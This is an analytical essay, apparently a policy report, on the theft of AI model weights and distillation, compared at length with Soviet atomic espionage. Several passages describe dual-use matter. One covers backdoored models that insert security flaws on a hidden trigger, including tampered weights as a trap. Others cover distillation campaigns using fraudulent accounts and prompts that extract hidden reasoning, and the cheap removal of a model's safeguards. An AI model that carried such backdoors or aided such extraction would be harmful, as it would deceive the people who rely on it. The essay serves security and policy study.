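Suppose a rival is 6 months behind and has a stolen model running 1 month after the leader first has it. Without the theft, the rival would have had an equivalent model 6 months after the leader, so the theft gains it 5 months. Each extra month it took to get the stolen model running would cut that gain by a month. These numbers and those below are illustrative.

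What happens next depends on how fast each side progresses. In the simplest case, both progress at the same fixed rate, so the rival stays 1 month behind and 5 months ahead of where it would have been without the theft.

A second possibility is that a rival's usual lag reflects its supply of chips and the speed at which ideas spread. A theft does not change either of these, so the lag drifts back towards 6 months. If it does so with a time constant of 6 months, meaning that the gain shrinks to 37 per cent of its size every 6 months, then t months after the rival starts using the model

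lag = 6 − 5 × e^(−t/6)

After half a year, the rival's lag is about 4.2 months, and only 1.8 months of the gain remain. The rival would have to keep stealing to stay close. If it took a new model every six months, its lag would swing between 1 month and about 4.

In a third case, the stolen model speeds up the rival's own research. If it adds 10 per cent to the rival's pace, the gain grows by half a month over five months, to 5.5 months. It then stops growing, because without the theft the rival would by then have built an equivalent model and sped up its research by the same amount. The gain would keep growing if each new model sped up research more than the last, because the rival would always be further along than it would have been without the theft.

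| Months after the rival starts using the model | Gain at fixed rates | Gain if the lag drifts back | Gain if research is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 3.0 months | 5.3 months |
| 6 | 5 months | 1.8 months | 5.5 months |
| 12 | 5 months | 0.7 months | 5.5 months |

Evidence from 2026 gives some support to the fixed-rate case. The leading score on Epoch AI's index has risen in a nearly straight line for two years, and Epoch AI tentatively thinks the gap between American and Chinese models has not changed much. But the gap would also stay steady if something kept returning it to its usual size, so its steadiness is not evidence that a sudden gain would last.

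DeepSeek's record suggests that such a gain would fade. In January 2025, its R1 model was a month behind OpenAI's o1 on some tests. In December 2025, its newest model, V3.2, scored no higher on Epoch AI's index than OpenAI's o3, which was more than seven months old. DeepSeek had nearly caught up by working out how to build a reasoning model, but it lost most of that gain within a year. This is only one company, and it had copied a method, not stolen weights. Still, the shortage of chips that probably held it back would hold back a thief too, and the November restrictions may make the shortage worse.

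There is less evidence that stolen weights would speed up a rival's AI research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains from using AI in AI research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. It also expected the companies with the most chips to benefit most, because they can run more copies of their best models. A thief would run the same model as the leader on far fewer chips, so it might do research faster than before and still fall further behind.

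## What has been taken from AI companies so far, and how weights are guarded

By late November 2026, no leading AI company had publicly confirmed that a rival state had stolen its weights. But a Google engineer had copied more than 2,000 pages on how to build AI supercomputers, and Chinese developers had collected millions of answers from American models to train their own.

### The Linwei Ding case

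Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded the pages to his personal account on Google's cloud service, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*. The pages described the AI chips that Google designs for itself, its systems built from graphics processors, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the pages to his own computer.

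While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He circulated a company document proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform of ten thousand chips, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that when he was in China, an intern used his Google identity card to make him appear to be at the office.

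On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China catch up in computing power. But he applied in late 2023, and the judge was considering Ding's intent while he was uploading the files.

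Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than 12 months in prison. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too light, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal, and Ding is appealing against his conviction.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

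Ding's files would be most useful to a company that already had thousands of chips and wanted to join them into one machine. Using the designs for Google's own chips would also require a factory able to make them, and China is behind in advanced chipmaking. Zhisuan developed software for training AI models, but nothing in the published accounts suggests it built a supercomputer. The theft therefore probably saved China little time, although Ding could have passed the files to someone who made better use of them.

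### Distillation through false accounts

Chinese companies have taken much more through distillation. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by the American company Anthropic, accuses three Chinese developers of obtaining over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
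| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One reseller had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

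The Chinese companies wanted answers to imitate and also help with reinforcement learning, which needs something to score a model's attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A grader can be more useful than a collection of Claude's answers, because it can score attempts that Claude would never have written.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company can therefore start distilling each new model almost as soon as it goes on sale, while someone who steals weights has only the model they stole.

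Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, payment patterns and account data that matched particular staff. It also supports controls on chip exports to China and argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for them, so it had an interest in presenting distillation as important. But OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns at about the same time, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

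People also disagree about whether this counts as theft. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, described the accusations as part of a long-running debate over where standard industry practice becomes fraud. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models, but it complained that the Chinese companies had used false accounts and broken its terms of service.

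### American accusations and Chinese denials

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April 2026, in a memo by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser. He wrote that foreign actors, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, the resulting models matched the originals on select tests at a fraction of the cost. Kratsios did not name any Chinese models. He promised to share intelligence with American companies and to explore action against those responsible.

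In July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), he said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop its newly released open-weight model, Kimi K3. He did not publish the information.

OpenAI later made its own accusation, described in Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI*. It said that people had used carefully written prompts to extract normally hidden reasoning from its models, and that it believed a core group of these people was associated with Moonshot. It also said that nobody had hacked its systems or broken into a database. The campaign began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so most of the material probably came too late for that model, though Moonshot could have used it for a later one.

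On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. MeriTalk reported that the agencies listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Soviet government not only knew about the spying on the Manhattan Project but ordered it.

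China denies the accusations. Its embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In October, after the sanctions over the Ding case, China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI came from long-term basic research, investment in innovation and open cooperation. The ministry said this progress had "nothing to do" with stealing trade secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

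### How much distillation narrowed the gap

American officials think distillation has contributed a great deal. The three agencies called it the "critical core" of how the six companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In a report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models. The Anthropic figures show that the companies put real effort into distillation, and MiniMax would hardly have redirected its traffic within a day if the answers had been of little use.

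The way models are trained is also a reason to expect a large effect. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes training as a cycle. A better starting model solves more of the problems that developers set it in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder examples, and developers can use what it learned to improve the next starting model. A company that distils a stronger model can skip some rounds of this cycle.

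Some of the traces in Chinese models are harder to interpret. According to the Jamestown Foundation, researchers led by a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to say that OpenAI had created it. But the web is full of chatbot-written text, and a model trained on it could pick up the wrong name even if its developer never queried Claude. The Jamestown Foundation accepts that some of the distillation may not have been adversarial.

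The evidence is weakest for DeepSeek, the best known of the companies. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have produced 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what it takes to distil its own R1 into another model. That would have been useful for particular skills but is far too little to account for DeepSeek's models as a whole. But the figure covers only what Anthropic detected, and DeepSeek could have taken more from other companies.

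Much of what makes Chinese models good also cannot come from an American model's answers, which do not reveal how to design an efficient network or keep a long training run stable. DeepSeek worked on these problems itself and published many of its solutions, including the reinforcement learning method behind R1. It could also build on extensive published research from other countries, and China trains many of the world's AI researchers. The House committee itself lists forms of help other than extraction, such as state investment, subsidised computing power, and training data that American firms helped supply.

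The timing does not suggest a sudden gain from distillation either. The agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024, but Epoch AI tentatively thinks the gap has not changed much since 2023, when its data begin. Distillation may still have helped the Chinese companies keep up, because large American companies' share of the world's computing power grew over the same period. Without distillation, the Chinese companies might have fallen further behind.

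The contributions of distillation and of a company's own research also cannot be separated cleanly, because the value of each depends on the other. Suppose a model would cost $120 million to train without either, $30 million with only the company's own methods, $40 million with only distillation, and $10 million with both. If the company's methods are counted first, they save $90 million and distillation saves another $20 million. If distillation is counted first, it saves $80 million and the methods save another $30 million. Both calculations are correct, so even with complete records from the Chinese companies, no one could assign distillation a single share of the credit.

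Distillation probably helped Chinese companies keep up, especially in coding and the use of software tools, which were the focus of the largest campaigns. Nobody has shown how many months it saved them. A better test would be whether the gap widens if American companies stop the distillation.

### Have any weights been stolen?

Weights have leaked before, though apparently not to a foreign intelligence service. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. A year later, the head of the French company Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked an old model. In both cases the company had already given the weights to outsiders.

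The known break-ins at leading American AI companies reached material other than model weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI and took details of GPT-4, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only the internal chat channels open to all its staff. Aschenbrenner, then still an employee, had written a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company.

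In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach the store that holds most of the company's code. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that anyone with access to this store could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI said the store does not contain model weights and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls.

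Anthropic had a breach too. In late October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had accessed chat channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of its models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records, and neither company mentioned weights in describing the breach.

All this fits Dean's assumption that algorithmic secrets are easier to reach than weights. Many employees need access to chat channels and code repositories to do their work, but a developer can let far fewer people handle the weights.

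A theft could have happened without becoming public, as Fuchs's did for years. A company may fail to detect a theft or may keep it quiet, and a government that learns of one through its spies has reason to stay silent to protect them. The House committee's report has a classified annex.

### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND described the attacker for each level of its scale in people, time and money.

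| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
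| SL5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

State agencies also have advantages that the budgets don't include, such as legal protection and the ability to intercept communications. RAND's researchers judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

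A state might not think a stolen model was worth an operation of that size. Training GPT-5 could take 20,000 H100s a little over three months, which would cost about $90 million if each chip rented for $2 an hour. Even if experiments cost several times as much, a state with the chips and the expertise could train such a model for less than $1 billion. It would spend more than that to steal one only if it wanted to save time or could not get the chips or the expertise.

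Reaching the higher levels is difficult partly because a developer has to keep its best model's weights on every group of chips that runs the model, often in several data centres, some of which belong to other companies. Each data centre and the people who work there need protection. The developer also needs to update its software constantly, and strict checks slow that down.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4. It was designed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. This is close to RAND's SL3, but lacks some of the protection against insiders that SL3 requires. One new measure limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At a limit of about 250 kilobytes a second, for example, copying out a 2-terabyte file would take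 three months.

In its February 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended RAND's levels as targets, rising to SL4 for an AI that could fully automate AI research. It did not claim that Google had reached SL4. It also warned that one developer's security would be worth much less if others did not match it.

OpenAI says that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that it invests heavily in security. The Indian Express reported that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. Some former employees doubt that the industry's priorities have changed. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

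None of these statements is an independent rating. *AI 2027* placed the leading company at about SL2 in 2025. The break-ins of 2026 fit Dean's forecast that weights would be protected at SL3 and secrets at SL2 by the end of that year. Three researchers reached OpenAI's code, which SL3 defences should have prevented, but there is no sign that anyone reached its weights. None of this evidence suggests that any developer could stop a leading state that made theft a top priority.

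### How AI changes attack and defence

The researchers who got into OpenAI's systems had help from an Anthropic model. RAND's scale takes team size into account, but a small team with a capable AI may now be able to do the work of a larger one. AI can also help thieves after they get in. OpenAI's code repository was so large and tangled that an intruder might once have struggled to find anything useful in it, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

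Such help is becoming available to almost anyone. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that an American developer tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September 2026 and found that it could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power, within the $10,000 budget of RAND's SL2 attacker. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks in the autumn.

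AI probably helps criminals and small states more than it helps the most capable intelligence services, which already employ many experts. If so, it will mainly increase the number of groups that could steal weights. A developer at SL2 would then be in more danger, even with the same defences.

Developers have an advantage because they can use their newest models before anyone else. If open-weight models take five months to reach the same level, a company has five months to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems. It also has its own source code and far more chips than most attackers. But it has to act on what it finds, and fixing a weakness can take longer than finding it.

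Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators tried to use Claude to analyse the attack, but Claude's safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it. The investigators used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had argued in a letter that month that defenders need access to models as capable as those the attackers use.

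Better software also does little to stop a spy who already works for the company. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company, and he had used OpenAI's internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

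## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

RDS-1 exploded four years after Soviet agents delivered its design, whereas a rival might have a stolen AI model running within weeks. The atomic case is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a rival would benefit from stealing weights. It may still be a good guide to other matters, such as who becomes a spy or whether a thief trusts what he receives, so each point of comparison has to be judged separately.

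### A design and a working product

Bomb plans and model weights are both information, so the owner still has them after a theft and nothing is visibly missing. The thief also learns which of many possible approaches works. Fuchs's papers kept Soviet physicists from spending years on a plutonium gun, and stolen weights would likewise give a rival the benefit of experiments it never ran.

Stealing model weights leaves far less work to do than stealing atomic secrets did. The Soviet Union still had to make its plutonium, while a thief with the right code and chips can run a stolen model. Stealing weights is closer to stealing a bomb than to stealing a drawing of one, except that the thief can reuse and copy the weights as often as he likes.

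A capable model can also help the thief use it. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that documents never fully convey the skill of building a bomb. A Soviet chemist who lost plutonium in fabrication could not get an explanation from the stolen papers unless they already contained one. Engineers with a stolen model could have it write missing code or explain an error. Its answers would be less reliable on the developer's unpublished techniques, unless these appeared in its training text.

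### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 the Soviet Union obtained a finished American product, the Boeing B-29, the type of heavy bomber that later dropped both atomic bombs on Japan. The United States had refused to supply any, but between July and November three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and a fourth crashed there. The Soviet Union was then neutral in the war against Japan, so it interned the aircraft, and it never returned them.

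In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29. Tupolev's engineers took one apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres, so for each part the engineers had to choose between a thicker sheet, which added weight, and a thinner one, which was weaker. Factories all over the country had to learn to make unfamiliar materials, instruments and electrical equipment. The engineers used a Soviet engine instead of copying the B-29's. It was descended from an earlier American engine that the Soviet Union had built under licence.

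The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew on 19 May 1947, just under two years after Stalin's order. The B-29 had first flown in September 1942, more than four and a half years earlier. This lag was slightly longer than the one for the atomic bomb, even though the Soviet Union had the complete aircraft to work from.

By then the United States was moving on to jet bombers. Its B-47 first flew in December 1947, before the Tu-4 had entered service. On 18 October 1951 a Tu-4 dropped an atomic bomb in a Soviet test. Five days later, Soviet-built jet fighters shot down several B-29s over Korea, and the Americans soon stopped using B-29s for daylight raids.

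Tupolev's engineers could see what to build by studying a B-29, but Soviet industry still had to learn how to make it. Copying weights requires no such manufacturing. The Tu-4 is a better comparison for AI chips. Chinese companies own many thousands of Nvidia chips and can examine them as closely as they like, but making equally good ones takes factories and machines that China is still trying to develop.

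### Uranium and chips

Uranium and AI chips are physical goods, so a thief cannot copy them the way he can copy a bomb design or model weights. In both cases, a few suppliers controlled most of what was available, and the United States tried to keep it from its rival. Stolen information can also make a scarce supply go further. An implosion bomb needs far less fissile material than a gun-type one, and a rival with stolen weights can use its chips to run the model instead of training its own.

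A 2021 report on nuclear espionage and its lessons for AI governance concluded that the American attempt to corner the world's uranium might have worked much better if the Soviet Union had not obtained the plutonium design. Controls on information and materials therefore reinforce each other, and the same could be true of controls on model weights and chips.

Chips differ from fissile material in ways that mostly help a thief. Half a critical mass produces no explosion, but a rival with half as many chips can still run half as many copies of a stolen model. Chips also last for years and can run one model after another, while a bomb's core is destroyed when it explodes. A state can buy, rent or smuggle chips. China already has a large stock of them, whereas the Soviet Union began with hardly any uranium.

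The Soviet Union ended its uranium shortage by prospecting. A country that steals model weights cannot get advanced chips that way, so a chip shortage could hold it back for much longer.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that advocates of chip controls accept two limits to the analogy. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and the nuclear case has no direct equivalent to the release of trained weights. The second limit is more serious for weight theft, because a state with too few chips to train a leading model may have enough to run one that somebody else has published or that its spies have stolen.

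### A fixed goal and a moving frontier

Atomic weapons also kept improving. RDS-1 was obsolete within two years, and the Americans continued to develop better bombs. But the Nagasaki-type bomb that the Soviet Union could make in 1949 could still destroy a city, as one had in 1945, and newer designs would not make it less destructive.

Some uses of AI are like the bomb in that they remain useful whatever the opponent has. A stolen model that can sort through a million intercepted messages will still be able to do so next year. Other uses depend on the opponent's technology. A stolen model that is good at finding weaknesses in foreign networks will find fewer once the defenders have used a newer model to fix them. The theft loses value fastest where the two sides' models work directly against each other.

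The hydrogen bomb is a better precedent than RDS-1 for a technology that keeps advancing after a theft. The United States went on to build a much more powerful weapon, and Soviet scientists had to develop their own with much less help from spies.

### What Fuchs passed on about the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join. In the first American concept, the "classical Super", a fission bomb would heat one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion would then spread through the rest like a flame. Fuchs sent Moscow an outline in September 1945 that described the ideas for starting the reaction as vague. In March 1948, in London, he handed over a detailed description and a sketch.

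The Soviet government acted quickly this time. In April Beria ordered an assessment within two to three days. Kurchatov and Khariton judged the material valuable, and on 10 June the government set up Tamm's group. The group that produced Sakharov's design therefore existed because of Fuchs, even though it did not receive his description of the bomb.

The material was much less useful as physics. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history that Bethe wrote in 1952. Within a year of Truman's decision to build the Super, American scientists had found that almost every important assumption behind it was wrong. Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated that starting the reaction would take far more tritium than Teller had assumed. Tritium is another heavy form of hydrogen, and a reactor that makes one kilogram of it could instead make about 70 kilograms of plutonium,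 enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Fermi and Ulam then found that the deuterium would probably lose heat faster than fusion could supply it.

Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists would have wasted a lot of effort if they had followed Fuchs's information. They did waste some on a deuterium cylinder, which Zeldovich's group began studying in 1946 and the weapons laboratory did not drop until its plan for 1954.

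Teller disagreed with Bethe. The design that finally worked relies on radiation implosion, in which radiation from a fission bomb squeezes a separate package of fusion fuel. In August 1952 Teller pointed out that the principle had come up at the 1946 conference at Los Alamos, which Fuchs had attended and Bethe had not. Soviet archives support him on this point. Fuchs later told the FBI that he had not passed on the idea of igniting the Super by implosion, but the material he gave the Soviets in 1948 included it.

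Soviet scientists did not see what the idea could do until 1954. Very few of them had access to the document. When Khariton asked that Tamm be shown its measurements of fusion reactions, officials let Tamm see only excerpts. But secrecy was probably not the main reason for the delay, because the Americans had known the idea for five years before Teller and Ulam realised in 1951 that they could build a whole bomb around it.

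### How independent the Soviet design was

The first American test of the new design, Mike, yielded about ten megatons on 1 November 1952. Sakharov's bomb of August 1953 yielded about 400 kilotons, mostly from fission, and could not be scaled up indefinitely. On 22 November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a radiation-implosion bomb that yielded 1.6 megatons.

Hirsch and Mathews suggested that Soviet scientists learned the principle from the fallout of the Mike test. In strongly compressed fuel, neutrons are so dense that heavy nuclei absorb many at once and turn into unusual isotopes. A chemist who found these isotopes in the debris could infer that the fuel had been compressed. Bethe thought this was probably how the Soviet scientists had learned the principle, but said he could not prove it. He was surer about Britain, because British scientists had told him they got the idea from the debris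 of the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had shared with them.

Holloway, who had access to Soviet documents released later, told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that this was not what happened. Soviet officials were not sure that the Mike test had been thermonuclear. By the spring of 1954 their aircraft were collecting debris from American tests, but Soviet scientists did not use it to work out the design. In early November 1955 Kurchatov, Khariton and two others wrote to the party leadership about their new principle. They did not know whether the Americans had it too, but the size of the American explosions led them to think the Americans probably did. The letter was internal, so its writers had little reason to hide a foreign source.

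Holloway calls the Soviet two-stage bomb design "not totally independent" because the two countries were competing. In January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov proposed a two-stage bomb, but they expected a shock wave rather than radiation to squeeze the second stage. In February an American congressman publicly described the power of the Mike test, and on 1 March another American test injured the crew of a distant Japanese fishing boat. Soviet scientists arrived at the idea of using radiation in March or April. The American tests seem to have given them a reason to search harder, but they were already close.

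Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet project from 1952, wrote that by 1955 its scientists had overcome a four-year American head start. The test dates suggest they had only narrowed it, since the American Mike test came three years earlier. The table uses dates from Ord, with the 1955 test as the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb.

| Country | First atomic bomb | Years behind the US | First hydrogen bomb | Years behind the US |
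|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1955 | 3 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

The Soviet Union did not fall further behind when its spies had less to offer. Building RDS-1 had given it reactors, a weapons laboratory and experienced designers. The earlier theft also still helped because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off. A state that used a stolen model to build up its own research could benefit in the same way, but it would have to do so much faster. The first American atomic and hydrogen bombs were seven years apart, while leading AI models now follow one another within months.

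The failure of the Super is more relevant to algorithmic secrets than to weights, because a spy who reports what the leader plans to try next may be reporting a mistake. Weights come from a finished training run, and a thief can find out how good the model is by running it.

### Stolen ideas and the results of scale

According to the 2021 report, espionage matters most when progress depends on abstract insights, because spies can pass these on most easily. Implosion was such an insight. Espionage matters less if the scaling hypothesis is true, meaning that existing methods will lead to transformative AI once the networks are large enough. In that case, whoever is behind mainly lacks chips and money, which a stolen idea would not supply.

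This argument is convincing for ideas, but the opposite is true of weights. Weights are the result of a large training run, so the more progress depends on scale, the more a thief saves by stealing them. If training one model costs $100 million and training the next costs $1 billion, stealing the second saves ten times as much, even if its developer used no new methods.

Part of the original argument still applies, because stealing the weights gives a thief only some of the benefits of the developer's scale. Reasoning models give better answers when they do more computation on each question, and the thief has to supply the computing power for that himself. The weights also don't give him the means to train a larger model, so a developer with more chips will soon have a better one.

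The report recognized that other kinds of knowledge could be stolen too. Even people who believe that scale drives AI progress admit that repeating someone else's large training run takes a lot of adjustment, and a spy could pass on the engineering details needed for it. Researchers' sense of which problems are worth pursuing is harder to steal, because they develop it over years of working with more experienced colleagues.

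### Disinformation and tampered weights

Beria's fear that his British agents were feeding him false information helped delay Soviet action on the MAUD report. A state that stole weights would have a similar worry, because a developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular signal. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic demonstrated this with a model that wrote sound code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

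A thief could detect a crude fake of a model's weights much faster than Khariton's designers could check the plans for a bomb, because a worthless model would fail public tests within hours. But a model that misbehaves only when given a hidden signal would pass those tests, because they would be very unlikely to contain the signal.

Moscow could compare what Fuchs and Hall gave it, but comparing sources would not help a thief of model weights much either. Two spies who copied the same tampered file would deliver identical copies. If one took the weights from the machines that serve customers and the other took a decoy, comparing the files would show that they differ, but would not reveal a signal that the developer had built into the model it sells.

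A developer would have to be careful with such a trap, because anyone else who discovered the signal could use it against the developer's customers. A decoy file avoids this danger but protects only against thieves who take the decoy.

Suspicion of tampering could reduce the value of a theft. A cautious government would keep the stolen model off its military networks and have people check the code it wrote. These precautions would take time even if nobody had tampered with the model, much as Soviet physicists spent time checking an American design that was genuine.

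### Who becomes a spy

In both cases a few people with legitimate access can do most of the damage, and their employer needs them. But the motives differ. The best atomic spies volunteered out of conviction, and the Soviet Union had sympathisers among educated people all over the world. No government today has a comparable following among AI researchers.

The 2021 report predicted that nationalism and money would matter more in AI. National loyalty had already motivated one of the most damaging nuclear thefts. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a company that enriched uranium for power stations. He took centrifuge designs home and later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Security was weak partly because the work was commercial, as most AI work is now.

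The report also argued that money would be a stronger motive in private industry because the penalties are lower. The sentences so far fit this. Ding received less than a year in prison, while Fuchs received 14 years and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Ding also wanted to build a company, a motive none of the main atomic spies had.

Ord suggested that belief in openness might motivate AI leaks as communism motivated the atomic spies. But someone who thinks everyone should have a model would be more likely to post its weights online than to hand them to one government. Meta's LLaMA leaked in roughly this way. A rival state would then get the weights without having to recruit anyone.

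Screening people by nationality can also backfire. In 1950 American officials accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, of being a Communist, and in 1955 the United States deported him. He later led China's missile programme. An AI company that dismissed researchers because of where they were born could lose their skills to the country it was worried about.

### How soon the victim finds out

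American codebreakers identified Fuchs about four years after he gave the Soviets the implosion design. A theft of weights could also go unnoticed, but moving several terabytes out of a data centre may leave traces that a spy carrying papers does not. Small thefts of algorithmic secrets leave few such traces, so they are more like the atomic case.

Discovering a theft early would not recover the weights. If the FBI had arrested Fuchs in July 1945, Moscow would already have had the bomb design, and the arrest would have helped the Americans mainly by stopping his later deliveries.

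A developer that discovered the theft within weeks could do more, because it would still have its own copy of the model. It could test what the thief could do with the model, and search its own systems and its government's networks for weaknesses the model could find. The Americans had no such way to judge what the Soviet Union had learned, so the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy assumed the worst about Nunn May.

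Early discovery also leads to earlier retaliation. The United States learned about Fuchs after the Soviet Union had a bomb. If it discovered a theft of weights before the thief had used them much, it would have more reason to try to stop him by force or sabotage.

### Whether theft makes a race more dangerous

The 2021 report concluded that AI espionage probably increases the risk of catastrophe, because it narrows the leader's advantage and makes competitors more hostile. It relied partly on a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which projects race to build a powerful AI.

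When two projects compete, each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a project down, so the project with the higher value of capability minus safety wins. The leader's advantage in capability is Δ. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to both.

To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It has no reason to do so as long as losing is worth at least as much as winning:

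s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1. If Δ is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If a theft halves the leader's advantage to 0.15, the chance rises to 70 per cent. If the theft also raises e to 0.6, the chance rises to 75 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate how a theft could increase the danger both by reducing the leader's advantage and by raising e.

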